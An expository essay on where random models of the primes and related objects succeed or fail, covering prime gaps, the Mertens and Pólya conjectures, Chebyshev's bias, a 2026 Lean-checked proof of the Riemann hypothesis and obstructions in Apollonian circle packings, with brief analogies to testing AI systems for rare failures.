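Pintz argues that mathematicians could have discovered all this about fifty years earlier. The twin-prime count made the need to correct for small divisors obvious, and Buchstab's result dates from 1937. Pintz also gives a simpler proof of Maier's theorem that needs only results on remainders known by 1918. For half a century, people who knew about the dependence assumed it would average out in longer intervals.

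### Revised predictions for the largest gaps

Granville revised the model to account for small divisors. In his version, a number with a prime factor below a limit slightly smaller than ln x cannot be prime. Each remaining number is prime independently of the others, with a probability raised to keep the overall density correct.

This changes the prediction for the largest gaps. Suppose an interval of length y, with y about (ln x)², starts just after a multiple of all the small primes. Its numbers with no small factor are in the same positions as those between 1 and y. A number up to y with no prime factor below √y is either 1 or prime, so there are about y/ln y of them. A typical interval of the same length has about 1.12 times as many, where 1.12 is again 2e^(−γ). Because the first interval has fewer candidates, it is more likely to contain no primes. The largest gaps in Granville's model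 are therefore at least about 1.12(ln x)², compared with (ln x)² in Cramér's.

Computation has not settled the choice between the two. Banks, Ford and Tao (2019) report in *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models* that, excluding a few gaps among the smallest primes, the highest ratio of a gap to (ln x)² up to 10¹⁸ is 0.9206, for the gap of 1,132 after the prime 1,693,182,318,746,371. At that point Cramér's formula gives about 1,230 and Granville's about 1,380. Cadwell's formula, ln x · (ln x − ln ln x), gives about 1,105 and fits the known gaps well, but its ratio to (ln x)² tends to 1, so it is too low in the long run if Granville is right.

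Neither prediction is close to being proved. The Riemann hypothesis implies an upper bound on prime gaps of order √x · ln x, which is about 40 billion for x = 10¹⁸. Granville's prediction for the same x is about 1,900.

### Primes are more regular than random numbers

Granville's correction agrees with Maier's theorem but does not remove a second discrepancy that Pintz describes, in the total number of primes up to N. Cramér's model predicts both that total and how far the true number will typically be from it, about √(N/ln N). Ekedahl's counts give the following comparison.

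| N | Predicted minus actual number of primes | Typical error in Cramér's model |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 130 | 270 |
| 10⁸ | 754 | 2,300 |
| 10¹⁰ | 3,104 | 21,000 |

At N = ten billion, the error is about a seventh of what the model predicts. The primes are more evenly spread than a random set would be, and the difference grows with N. In 1920, some fifteen years before he introduced the model, Cramér proved that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the actual error is on average at most of the order of √N/ln N, which is smaller than the model's by a factor of √(ln N).

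Pintz proved that no reasonable adjustment can fix this while the random choices remain independent. The theorem covers any model that starts with a set of candidates containing all the primes and chooses among them independently, with probabilities that give the right overall density. A choice with probability p adds p(1 − p) to the variance. To bring the total variance down to the level seen in the primes, nearly every p has to be close to 1. Nearly all the candidates must then be primes already, so building the model requires knowing in advance which numbers are prime. This is a more serious limitation than an overlooked divisor, because it rules out a whole class of models.

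Montgomery and Soundararajan, in *Primes in short intervals*, found evidence of the same regularity in intervals of intermediate length. For intervals of length H among numbers up to N, Cramér's model gives a variance proportional to ln N, but they conjecture that it is proportional to ln(N/H). The true variance would then be half the model's figure if H is √N, and a tenth of it if H is N^0.9. In these cases the presumption of independence overstates how much the primes vary, whereas in Maier's intervals it understates the variation.

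### A model with dependent choices

Banks, Ford and Tao proposed a model in which the choices are dependent. For each prime p, they pick one remainder at random and delete every number that leaves that remainder when divided by p. The sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for listing primes, always deletes the numbers with remainder 0 and uses primes up to √n. Stopping at √n in the random version would leave 12 per cent too many numbers, so Banks and colleagues use primes up to about n^0.56 to match the density of the primes.

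The same random choices determine whether n and n + 2 survive, so the twin-prime correction does not have to be added afterwards. Banks and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, the random set satisfies the Hardy–Littlewood formulas for pairs and for a wide range of larger patterns. They also proved an error bound for the total count of slightly more than √x · (ln x)^1.5. This bound is larger than the typical error for the primes, so it does not establish whether the model removes the discrepancy that Pintz describes.

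The prediction for the largest gap depends on how few numbers can remain in a given interval after someone chooses one remainder to delete for each prime. Mathematicians do not know this minimum. The known bounds allow the largest gaps in the model to be anywhere from about 1.12(ln x)² to a quantity that grows slightly faster than (ln x)². Many number theorists expect the lower figure, but Banks and colleagues list finding even a heuristic reason for this as an open problem.

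| Model | What is random | Right twin-prime formula? | Largest gap below x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramér | Whether each number is prime | No | About (ln x)² |
| Granville | Whether each number without small factors is prime | Yes | At least about 1.12(ln x)² |
| Banks, Ford and Tao | Which remainder to delete for each prime | Yes | About 1.12(ln x)² if the common expectation is right, otherwise more |

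### Two conjectures that cannot both be true

Hardy and Littlewood's formula for twin primes is one case of the prime tuples conjecture, which covers other patterns of primes too. The numbers n, n + 2 and n + 4 cannot all be prime beyond 3, 5, 7, because 3 always divides one of them. If no prime rules out a pattern in this way, the conjecture predicts that the pattern occurs infinitely often and gives a formula for how often, using the same corrections for small divisors that produced the factor of 1.32.

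In 1923 Hardy and Littlewood also conjectured that π(x + y) ≤ π(x) + π(y), where π(x) is the number of primes up to x, and x and y are at least 2. This means that a run of y consecutive numbers further along never contains more primes than the first y numbers. The conjecture seems plausible because primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and nobody has found an exception.

Douglas Hensley and Ian Richards proved in the early 1970s that the two conjectures contradict each other. They constructed an unblocked pattern that fits into a run of y numbers but has more than π(y) members. The pattern consists of the primes up to y/2 and their negatives, leaving out the smallest primes. There are more primes between 1 and y/2 than between y/2 and y, so the primes up to y/2 and their negatives together number more than π(y). For large y, the total still exceeds π(y) after the smallest primes are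 removed, and they proved that no prime blocks the resulting pattern. If the tuples conjecture is true, this pattern occurs infinitely often among the primes, and each occurrence violates the inequality.

Thomas Engelsma later used a computer to find an unblocked pattern of 447 numbers within a run of 3,159. Only 446 primes are smaller than 3,159. The tuples conjecture implies that some run of 3,159 numbers contains 447 primes, but the first such run is expected to lie between about 10¹⁷⁴ and 10¹¹⁹⁸, too far out to reach by checking runs one after another.

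Most number theorists expect the inequality to fail rather than the tuples conjecture. The tuples conjecture has an explicit derivation and accurately predicts the counts of many different patterns. The inequality relies on a general impression that primes become rarer, which is weak evidence about the densest possible run. Neither conjecture has been proved, and the tuples conjecture includes the unsolved twin prime conjecture as a special case.

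### Why the averages were more accurate than the extremes

Cramér's model gives the wrong frequency for almost every spacing between primes, yet it describes typical short intervals well. The correction factor is 0 for odd spacings, about 1.32 for spacings of 2 and 4, and about 2.64 for a spacing of 6. The factors average 1 over all spacings, so the errors cancel when counting all pairs in an interval. Patrick Gallagher used this to show that, if the tuples conjecture is true, the number of primes in intervals a few times ln x long follows the distribution that Cramér's model predicts. *A heuristic study of the distribution of primes* (2018) reports that numerical results match that prediction very closely.

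The errors do not cancel in the intervals that Maier and Granville used, because each starts next to a number divisible by many small primes, and the effects of those primes reinforce one another. A random sample would almost never include such an interval, but the largest gap or the most crowded interval is likely to be one. Ekedahl defends Cramér's model by saying that it seems to work for small and large intervals and that Maier's counterexample concerns medium-sized ones. That is fair for typical counts, but Granville's correction changes the prediction for the largest gap, which Cramér introduced the model to make.

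Cramér's and Granville's models use the same density of primes, but only finitely many gaps between primes near x are longer than 1.05(ln x)² in Cramér's model, while infinitely many are in Granville's. An estimate of how often an AI model fails on ordinary requests is like the count of twin primes, because errors in different cases can cancel and tests can check the result. A claim that the model will never fail catastrophically is more like a prediction about the largest gap, because it depends on the inputs where several overlooked dependences act in the same direction.

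## The Mertens conjecture: where the heuristic was right and the numerical evidence was wrong

In 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved a conjecture that Franz Mertens had proposed in 1897. A simple random model also implies that the conjecture is false, although computers have now checked it for every number up to 10¹⁶ and found no exception.

The Mertens conjecture concerns the Möbius function μ(n), which is 0 if the square of a prime divides n, as 2² divides 12. Otherwise μ(n) is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The Mertens function M(x) is the running total of μ(n) from n = 1 to x.

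| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ(n) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| M(n) | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −1 |

Mertens worked out M(x) by hand up to 10,000 and conjectured that its size is less than √x for all x above 1. According to *Practical Computations of the Mertens Function* (Hurst, 2026), Robert von Sterneck extended the tables to selected values up to five million and proposed a stronger bound of ½√x for x above 200, but in 1963 Neubauer used a computer to show that this bound fails near 7.76 billion.

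Mertens's own bound held up much better. Hurst (2016), in *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture*, calculated every value of M(x) up to x = 10¹⁶. In that range, the ratio M(x)/√x stayed between −0.525 and 0.571 for x above 200. Individual values calculated at much larger x are no closer to the bound.

| x | M(x) | M(x)/√x |
|---|---|---|
| 7,766,842,813 | 50,286 | 0.571 |
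| 71,578,936,427,177 | −4,440,015 | −0.525 |
| 10¹⁶ | −3,195,437 | −0.032 |
| 10²³ | 62,467,771,689 | 0.198 |
| 10²⁴ | 7,189,337,839 | 0.007 |
| 10²⁵ | −258,560,632,948 | −0.082 |

### Coin tosses in place of the Möbius function

The nonzero values of μ(n) have no obvious pattern, so a heuristic argument replaces them with independent tosses of a fair coin, +1 or −1. About 61 per cent of whole numbers (6/π²) have no repeated prime factor, so M(x) becomes a sum of about 0.61x random signs. The typical size of such a sum is about the square root of the number of terms, or 0.78√x. At any given x, the sum has about a 20 per cent chance of lying outside ±√x.

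The law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem in probability, gives the size of the largest peaks. With probability 1, a sum of k fair signs repeatedly gets close to √(2k ln ln k) but exceeds it by any fixed percentage only finitely often. With k = 0.61x, the peaks are about 1.10√(x ln ln x). The factor √(ln ln x) grows extremely slowly but has no upper limit, so under the model, the sum breaks Mertens's bound infinitely often with probability 1. According to *Analytic Number Theory and Algebraic Asymptotic Analysis* (2024), Good and Churchhouse, and also Lévy, conjectured that M(x) itself has peaks of this order.

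The model also predicts that violations should appear early. Over each tenfold increase in x, the random sum has a little under a 30 per cent chance of staying within ±√x. Its chance of staying there from 200 to 10¹⁶ is less than one in ten million. Hurst's calculation is therefore overwhelming evidence against describing M(x) as a sum of coin tosses.

It is much weaker evidence for Mertens's bound. The true signs could be more regular than coin tosses and still have a sum that eventually passes √x. The 3/N rule for clean tests doesn't apply either, because it requires tests drawn at random from all the cases, and these 10¹⁶ cases all come from the beginning of an infinite list.

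### Waves in place of coin tosses

A better model comes from the Riemann zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, which mathematicians extend to complex values of s. The Riemann hypothesis says that all its zeros have the form ½ + iγ, apart from some well-understood ones at the negative even numbers. If this is true and no zero is repeated, M(x)/√x is a sum of waves, one for each zero with γ above 0, plus a small error:

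M(x)/√x ≈ sum of 2α cos(γ ln x − ψ).

The numbers α and ψ depend only on the zero. The lowest zero has γ = 14.13 and produces the largest wave, which swings between −0.18 and +0.18 and repeats each time x grows by 56 per cent. The next two waves reach only about 0.08 and 0.06. Dozens of waves have to peak at nearly the same x for the total to pass 1.

Here the presumption of independence applies to the timing of the waves. The linear independence conjecture is that whole-number multiples of different γs, positive or negative, never add up to zero unless all the multiples are zero. If it is true, every alignment of a finite set of waves eventually occurs, at least approximately. In 1942 Albert Ingham proved that M(x)/√x would then be unbounded in both directions, because the heights of the waves add up to infinity.

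Ng writes in *The distribution of the summatory function of the Möbius function* that Ingham's result put the Mertens conjecture in serious doubt long before anyone disproved it. Mathematicians had very little direct evidence for linear independence, but they had no reason to expect the zeros to satisfy the exact relations that would violate it. For the next four decades, this heuristic argument suggested the conjecture was false, while ever longer tables showed no exception to it.

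### A disproof without a counterexample

Odlyzko and te Riele used another theorem of Ingham's that does not require linear independence. It concerns a sum of finitely many of the waves, with weights that shrink towards zero. If this sum reaches some value at even one point, then M(x)/√x gets at least nearly that high infinitely often. They therefore only had to find one point where the sum exceeds 1.

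Trying points one after another would have taken far too long, so Odlyzko and te Riele turned the search into a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions (Kim and Nguyen, 2025, *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*). A grid point close to a suitable target gives a value of ln x at which many waves peak together. Using LLL, a then recent algorithm, to find such points, they proved that M(x)/√x rises above 1.06 and falls below −1.009, both infinitely often. Hurst later used the same method to move these figures to 1.826 and −1.837.

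This method never calculates M(x) itself, so it doesn't produce an explicit counterexample. In 1987 Pintz proved that if a similar sum of waves is large enough at ln x = y, there is a counterexample below e^(y + √y). For the 1985 data, this puts the first counterexample below exp(3.21 × 10⁶⁴). By 2023 better searches had lowered the bound to exp(1.017 × 10²⁹).

Kim and Nguyen lowered the upper bound on the first counterexample to exp(1.96 × 10¹⁹), a number with about 8.5 × 10¹⁸ digits. Finding their best point took about half a day on a single processor core. The first counterexample lies between 10¹⁶ and that bound, and nobody has calculated M(x) at a counterexample.

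### Right about the verdict, wrong about the size

The coin-toss and wave models give different probabilities that M(x)/√x exceeds a large value V. With coin tosses, the probability falls roughly as exp(−V²/1.22). With waves whose timing is independent, Ng found a probability of the form exp(−exp(cV^(4/5))), which falls far faster.

This form follows from a conjecture by Steven Gonek and Dennis Hejhal, which implies that the heights of the waves with γ up to T have a sum of order (ln T)^(5/4). The waves can add up to V only if nearly all those with γ up to about T = exp(V^(4/5)) line up. Each additional wave that has to line up multiplies the probability by a factor below 1, and the number of these waves is exponential in V^(4/5).

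M(x)/√x changes noticeably only when x grows by some percentage, so there are roughly ln x separate chances of a peak up to x. The highest peak to expect is therefore one that a single chance reaches with probability about 1/ln x. Its height is of order √(ln ln x) for coin tosses and (ln ln ln x)^(5/4) for waves. Gonek conjectured the figure for waves before Ng arrived at it independently.

| | Coin tosses | Waves with independent timing | Observed or proved |
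|---|---|---|---|
| Typical size of M(x)/√x | 0.78 | About 0.17 | 0.2 or less at 10¹⁶, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ |
| Share of x that violate Mertens's bound | 20% | Above zero but very small | None from 2 to 10¹⁶ |
| Height of the peaks | About 1.10√(ln ln x) | Of order (ln ln ln x)^(5/4) | 0.571 up to 10¹⁶; above 1.826 infinitely often |

The shares in the table give equal weight to each tenfold range of x. The coin-toss model greatly overestimates how often violations occur. In a safety estimate, an error in this direction would only make the estimate too cautious, but we cannot tell from the assumption of independence which direction the error will take. In the short intervals that Maier studied, assuming independence led to an underestimate of how often large deviations occur.

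Mathematicians also used numerical evidence to forecast where the first counterexample would be, and the forecast was wrong. Kotnik and van de Lune fitted the known peaks of M(x)/√x with the formula ½√(ln ln ln x), which reaches 1 at exp(5.15 × 10²³). Kim and Nguyen's counterexample is at a much smaller x. At that x the formula gives 0.974, while their smoothed sum has a size of about 1.007. This 3 per cent discrepancy in height made the forecast of ln x too high by a factor of at least 26,000.

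Data of this kind can hardly distinguish one growth formula from another. Kim and Nguyen report that the surviving conjectures all include a power of ln ln ln x, with an exponent of 1/2, 1 or 5/4. This triple logarithm is only 1.28 at x = 10¹⁶ and 3.79 at their upper bound.

### Pólya's conjecture and the count of primes

In 1919 George Pólya asked a similar question about all whole numbers, including those with repeated prime factors. Each number n has the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. Pólya conjectured that L(x), the sum of these values up to x, is never positive for x of 2 or more. In other words, at least half of the numbers up to x have an odd number of prime factors.

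Haselgrove disproved the conjecture in 1958, and the smallest counterexample is x = 906,150,257. The violation there is very slight, as L(x) never exceeds 829, or about 0.03√x, in the surrounding region.

With coin tosses, the chance that the total would stay at or below zero for so long is about one in 40,000. The regularity in the data was real, because L(x)/√x is a sum of waves like those for M(x)/√x plus a constant of about −0.68. L(x) is therefore positive only when the waves add up to more than 0.68. Pólya mistook this strong tendency for a rule without exceptions. The coin-toss model leaves out the constant, but it correctly predicts that L(x) will change sign.

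The number of primes up to x, written π(x), gives a more extreme example. The standard estimate, li(x), adds up the density 1/ln t over the range, much as Cramér's model does. It has been too high in every calculation so far, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that π(x) overtakes li(x) infinitely often. plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, a fact-checking page that draws on papers by Jan Büthe and by Kuok Fai Chao and Roger Plymen, reports that π(x) never overtakes li(x) up to 10¹⁹ but has been proved to do so near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. That is the best current estimate of the first crossover, though nobody has ruled out an earlier one.

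This bias arises because li(x) is a better estimate of a combined count, in which each prime counts as 1, each square of a prime as ½, each cube as ⅓ and so on, than of the primes alone. The combined count is larger by about half the number of primes up to √x, mainly because of the squares.

| x | li(x) minus π(x) | Half the number of primes up to √x |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 130 | 84 |
| 10⁸ | 754 | 615 |
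| 10¹⁰ | 3,104 | 4,796 |

Waves make up most of the remaining difference between π(x) and li(x), and π(x) overtakes li(x) only when enough of them line up to cancel the shortfall. In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated, assuming the Riemann hypothesis and linear independence, that π(x) is ahead for only about 0.00000026 of all x, again with equal weight for each tenfold range. The observation that li(x) is too high is therefore very reliable for a randomly chosen x, even though it fails infinitely often.

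### Chebyshev's bias

The same mechanism explains Chebyshev's observation that primes of the form 4k + 3 tend to outnumber those of the form 4k + 1. Up to 100 there are 13 of the form 4k + 3 and 11 of the form 4k + 1. Up to a million there are 39,322 and 39,175. The obvious heuristic assigns each odd prime to one of the two forms by a fair coin toss, so it predicts equal counts apart from random variation.

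Squares again cause the imbalance. The square of any odd number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, so the squares of odd primes all have the form 4k + 1. The heuristic predicts that, apart from oscillations, the forms 4k + 1 and 4k + 3 balance when primes and their powers are counted together. Since the squares all add to the 4k + 1 count, that form must have fewer primes. The expected difference up to a million is about 84, and the actual difference is 147.

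With coin tosses, the typical difference would be about 280, so a difference of 147 would not be suspicious on its own. The bias is noticeable because the true fluctuations are much smaller than those of coin tosses, which keeps primes of the form 4k + 3 ahead nearly all the time. Primes of the form 4k + 1 first take the lead at x = 26,861, and Littlewood's methods show that they do so infinitely often. Rubinstein and Sarnak calculated that 4k + 3 leads for 99.59 per cent of values of x, again assuming linear independence and a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis.

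In this case numerical evidence helped correct the heuristic by revealing a dependence that nobody had thought of. Pólya's conjecture and the comparison with li(x) could have done the same. All three patterns were signs that the argument was missing a term, but none was evidence that exceptions never occur.

### The Riemann hypothesis and its proof

Coin tosses also predict that the Riemann hypothesis is true. For x above some point, the random sum stays below x^(1/2 + ε) with probability 1, however small the positive number ε is, because any power of x eventually outgrows √(ln ln x). The connection with the hypothesis comes from the formula

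1/ζ(s) = s × the integral of M(x)/x^(s+1) from 1 to infinity,

which holds when the real part of s is above 1. If M(x) grows no faster than x^(1/2 + ε) for every ε, the integral stays finite whenever the real part of s is above ½. Then 1/ζ(s) is finite there too, so ζ(s) has no zeros in that region. The remaining zeros at issue come in pairs placed symmetrically about real part ½, so they must all lie exactly on that line. The reverse also holds, so this limit on the growth of M(x) is equivalent to the hypothesis.

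Before the proof, explicit bounds on M(x) were far weaker. *Optimal bounds for sums of bounded arithmetic functions* (2025) gives an upper limit of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ x + 11.4√x, based on zeros with γ up to about ten billion. At x = 10²⁵ this limit is about 6,000 times the actual size of M(x), and for larger x it eventually grows in proportion to x rather than √x.

Levent Alpöge, who worked on the problem with Claude, released the proof on 20 November 2026. It is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a system that checks proofs by computer. The Lean and Mathlib communities published the primary account of the checking, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the next day.

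Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent programs confirmed that it proves the standard formal version of the hypothesis. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

The checks do not show why the hypothesis is true, as Torres (2026) also notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". A heuristic argument, by contrast, offers a reason but not certainty. The comparison with coin tosses gave such a reason for the Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians cannot yet say how closely it resembles the actual reason the hypothesis is true.

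The proof confirms the model's exponent, ½, but not its finer predictions, some of which the data had already contradicted. Those errors didn't matter here because the hypothesis requires only that M(x) not be too large, and the coin-toss model overestimates its size.

Many theorems that assumed the hypothesis now hold unconditionally:

- For x of at least 2,657, li(x) differs from π(x) by less than √x ln x/(8π). At one million this allows an error of about 550, compared with the actual 130.
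- The bound of order √x ln x on the gaps between primes no longer needs an assumption. Nor do Selberg's theorem on short intervals and Cramér's bound on the average error in counting primes.
- The size of M(x) is at most of order √x · exp(c ln x/ln ln x) for some constant c.

The bound on M(x) is still far above the peaks that either random model predicts. In *Partial sums of the Möbius function* (2007), Kannan Soundararajan notes that even with an unproved improvement to one step, his method would only give a bound of √x · exp(C(ln ln x)³), well above Gonek's conjecture. Gonek found, and Ng published, a smaller bound of order √x(ln x)^(3/2), but it depends on a further conjecture about how steeply the zeta function crosses its zeros.

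The work on Chebyshev's bias needs the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers primes sorted by remainder. Alpöge's code also contains a proof of this, but Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that by 26 November the Lean groups had certified only the original hypothesis. The linear independence conjecture is still open, and nobody has proved without it that M(x)/√x is unbounded, although the coin-toss and wave heuristics both predict that it is.

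## Circle packings and polynomials: heuristics defeated by hidden algebraic laws

The heuristic argument and the numerical evidence disagreed about the Mertens conjecture, but both supported the local-global conjecture about circle packings. A theorem also showed that the local-global conjecture holds for almost every number it covers. In 2023, four mathematicians at the University of Colorado Boulder proved that the conjecture is false for most types of packing.

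### A packing with whole-number curvatures

The curvature of a circle is 1 divided by its radius. In 1643 René Descartes found that if four circles all touch one another, their curvatures a, b, c and d satisfy

(a + b + c + d)² = 2(a² + b² + c² + d²).

A circle that encloses the other three has negative curvature. For example, the curvatures −3, 5, 8 and 8 make both sides equal to 324.

If we remove one of the four circles, exactly one other circle touches the remaining three. When the removed circle has curvature a, the new one has curvature 2(b + c + d) − a. In the example:

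- Replacing −3 gives 2(5 + 8 + 8) + 3 = 45.
- Replacing 5 gives 2(−3 + 8 + 8) − 5 = 21.
- Replacing either 8 gives 2(−3 + 5 + 8) − 8 = 12.

Each new circle forms further groups of four with its neighbours. The next round gives circles with curvatures 20, 29, 44, 53, 77, 108 and 117. The process continues forever, filling the gaps with ever smaller circles to form an Apollonian circle packing. All the curvatures are whole numbers, because the rule only doubles, adds and subtracts.

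Every curvature in this packing leaves a remainder of 0, 5, 8, 12, 20 or 21 when divided by 24. Other packings allow a different set of six or eight remainders. Elena Fuchs proved that no other divisor imposes a further restriction. The local-global conjecture is that every sufficiently large number with an allowed remainder is the curvature of some circle in the packing. Five mathematicians proposed a version of it in 2003, and *Some experiments with integral Apollonian circle packings* (Fuchs and Sanden, 2010) stated it precisely.

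### Why mathematicians believed the conjecture

The heuristic argument starts from the fact that a packing has about c · x^1.3057 circles with curvature up to x, where c depends on the packing. Only a quarter or a third of whole numbers have an allowed remainder, so the average number of circles per allowed number grows in proportion to x^0.3057. If the circles fell on allowed numbers at random, an allowed number that receives m circles on average would receive none with probability e^(−m). Because m grows as a power of x, the sum of these probabilities over all allowed numbers is finite, so the argument predicts that only finitely many are missing.

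Fuchs and Sanden checked two packings for missing numbers up to 500 million. The packing (−1, 2, 2, 3) had none above a million. In the packing (−11, 21, 24, 28), two of the six remainders, 13 and 21, had none above 100 million, but the other four still had some. For curvatures between 400 and 500 million, the calculated averages ranged from 24 to 73 circles per number, and those four remainders had the lowest averages. Fuchs and Sanden therefore attributed the missing numbers to low averages and expected such omissions to disappear among larger numbers.

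Two years later, *On the Local-Global Conjecture for integral Apollonian gaskets* (Bourgain and Kontorovich, 2012) proved that the number of allowed numbers missing up to N is at most of order N^(1−η) for some positive η. The proportion of allowed numbers that are missing therefore falls to zero. This seemed to leave little room for doubt, but the theorem would still hold if every perfect square were missing, because the proportion of whole numbers that are squares also falls to zero.

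### How two students found the pattern

Summer Haag and Clyde Kertzer joined a research project in the summer of 2023 that had no definite goal, according to CU Boulder's *CU students follow their noses, disprove math conjecture* (2023). Quanta Magazine's *Two Students Unravel a Widely Believed Math Conjecture* (2023) reports that they plotted which pairs of curvatures occur together in some packing, expecting a few missing pairs among small numbers and none among large ones. Plots of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers showed nothing unusual, but when Haag extended them to 10,000 by 10,000, one plot had regular rows and columns of missing pairs that did not thin out as the numbers grew.

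James Rickards, who had written the underlying code, first suspected a bug but changed his mind within half a day. The plot showed that a curvature of the form 24m² never occurs in the same packing as one of the form 8n² with n not divisible by 3. For instance, no packing contains both 8 and 24. The group posted a proof about three weeks after first discussing the plot.

### The rule behind the missing squares

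*The local-global conjecture for Apollonian circle packings is false* (Haag, Kertzer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its method with the packing (−3, 5, 8, 8), which contains no circle of square curvature. The circle of curvature 5 touches circles of curvature −3, 8, 12, 20, 45, 53 and 108. Divided by 5, these curvatures leave remainders 2, 3, 2, 0, 0, 3 and 3, but perfect squares leave only 0, 1 or 4. The curvatures that are not multiples of 5 therefore cannot be squares, and a formula that Peter Sarnak found in 2007 shows that the same is true for every other circle touching this one.

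The formula gives every circle a sign. If the curvature is an odd prime, the sign is +1 when its neighbours leave the same remainders as squares and −1 when they do not, ignoring neighbours that are multiples of the prime. For other curvatures, we multiply the signs for the prime factors, counting repeats. The proof then has three steps:

- Quadratic reciprocity, a law that Carl Friedrich Gauss proved around 1800, relates whether a looks like a square on division by b to whether b looks like a square on division by a. All the curvatures in this packing leave remainder 0 or 1 on division by 4, and in that case the two answers agree. Two touching circles therefore have the same sign if their curvatures share no factor.
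- A chain of such circles connects any two circles in the packing, so they all have the same sign. The circle of curvature 5 shows that the sign is −1.
- A circle of square curvature would have the sign +1, because each prime factor occurs an even number of times. The packing therefore has no such circle.

The remainder test allows the squares 36, 144, 324 and so on, but none of them ever appears. A similar argument rules out numbers of the form 6n², including the allowed numbers 24, 96, 216 and so on. Up to ten billion, these two families contain about 37,000 of the 2.5 billion allowed numbers. Testing allowed numbers at random would find one of these about once in 67,000 tests, whereas testing only allowed squares would find a failure every time. If an AI model's failures followed a rule of this kind, random tests would rarely reveal them, but an attacker who knew the rule could cause them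 at will.

Haag and colleagues call such a rule a reciprocity obstruction. They sort packings into 14 types and find obstructions in 12. Most of these obstructions exclude numbers of the form n², 2n², 3n² or 6n². Some packings also have a finer invariant, based on a reciprocity law for fourth powers, that excludes numbers of the form n⁴, 4n⁴, 9n⁴ or 36n⁴.

| Packing | Families that never appear | Other missing numbers up to 10¹⁰ | Largest of these |
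|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2, 2, 3) | None known | 61 | 97,287 |
| (−3, 5, 8, 8) | n², 6n² | 676 | 3,122,880 |
| (−11, 21, 24, 28) | n², 3n² | 21,003 | 176,441,136 |
| (−8, 12, 25, 25) | n⁴, 4n⁴, 9n⁴, 36n⁴ | 47,070 | 517,280,220 |

### What earlier data could have shown

The usual check of remainders could not have revealed the rule, because Fuchs had already found every restriction of that kind. Checking whether the conjecture held for most numbers would not have helped either. But the rule could have been found in 2010 from the list of missing numbers in (−11, 21, 24, 28). The four remainders that still had gaps are the same four for which the conjecture is false. Between 200 million and 500 million, about 6,500 allowed numbers are missing, and every one is a square or three times a square.

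The heuristic also implied that these gaps were suspicious. For example, 20,002² = 400,080,004 has an allowed remainder, and numbers of about that size with that remainder occur as curvatures 37 times on average. If circles were distributed at random among these numbers, the probability that 400,080,004 would never occur would be about 10⁻¹⁶. Fuchs and Sanden could predict the averages but not how much individual counts would vary, so they had no reliable figure for how many gaps to expect. They considered circles of square curvature only to show that there were too few to affect a count of primes. Their averages imply roughly 200,000 such circles with curvature up to 500 million in this packing, but there are none.

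The choice of examples also hid the problem. Alex Kontorovich told Quanta Magazine that people believed the conjecture mostly because two or three well-studied packings followed it so closely. The packing (−1, 2, 2, 3) is among them, and it belongs to one of the two types with no known obstruction. The refutation came 20 years after the first version of the conjecture, and Kontorovich said, "We're all kicking ourselves that we didn't find it 20 years ago." The refutation relies on Gauss's law and on a formula that had been known since 2007.

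Haag and colleagues now conjecture that only finitely many allowed numbers are missing outside the known families. Their evidence is again numerical. They tested three packings of every known type, up to limits between 10¹⁰ and 10¹², and each limit was more than ten times the largest unexplained missing number. They also suspect that some other families of squares may appear less often than expected without disappearing.

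Later work suggests that such obstructions are common. *The Local-Global Conjecture is False for Generalized Circle Packings* (2025) extends the refutation to a wider class of packings. *Eisenstein circle packings and the Eisenpint Schmidt arrangement* (2026) finds missing families of the form 6n² and 3(2n + 1)² in packings where division by 3 imposes no restriction. In the Apollonian case, the only primes in the multipliers were 2 and 3, the same primes that restrict the remainders, so that pattern would have been a poor guide to finding other obstructions. However, Kontorovich has proved a local-global conjecture for certain packings of spheres.

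### Polynomials that always factor

Mathematicians often use polynomials as a simplified model of the whole numbers. D'Alessandro (2023), in *Unrealistic Models in Mathematics*, explains that the two systems share much of their algebra and that many conjectures about whole numbers have polynomial counterparts that are easier to prove. The coefficients come from a finite field, such as the two-element field, which contains only 0 and 1 and in which 1 + 1 = 0. Irreducible polynomials, which do not factor into polynomials of lower degree, take the place of primes. About one in n polynomials of degree n is irreducible.

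In 1962 Richard Swan published an example for which the usual heuristic for primes fails. It consists of the polynomials g⁸ + u³, where g is any polynomial in the variable u over the two-element field. There are 2^d choices of g with degree d, and each gives a polynomial of degree 8d, so the heuristic predicts that about 2^d/(8d) of them are irreducible. For d from 1 to 10, these predictions add up to about 30, but g⁸ + u³ factors for every g.

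Correcting for small divisors, as one does for twin primes, changes nothing here. In any finite field that contains the two-element field, every element has exactly one eighth root. Each irreducible polynomial therefore divides g⁸ + u³ as often, over all choices of g, as it divides a random polynomial, so the correction factor is exactly 1.

The law concerns whether the number of irreducible factors is even or odd. Swan used a theorem about the discriminant, a number calculated from a polynomial's coefficients. The theorem goes back to Ludwig Stickelberger in 1897. Let G be a polynomial with whole-number coefficients that matches g when we keep only whether each coefficient is odd or even. If g⁸ + u³ has no repeated factor, the discriminant of G⁸ + u³ leaves remainder 1 or 5 on division by 8. If the remainder is 1, the degree of g⁸ + u³ and its number of irreducible factors are both even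 or both odd. If the remainder is 5, one is even and the other is odd.

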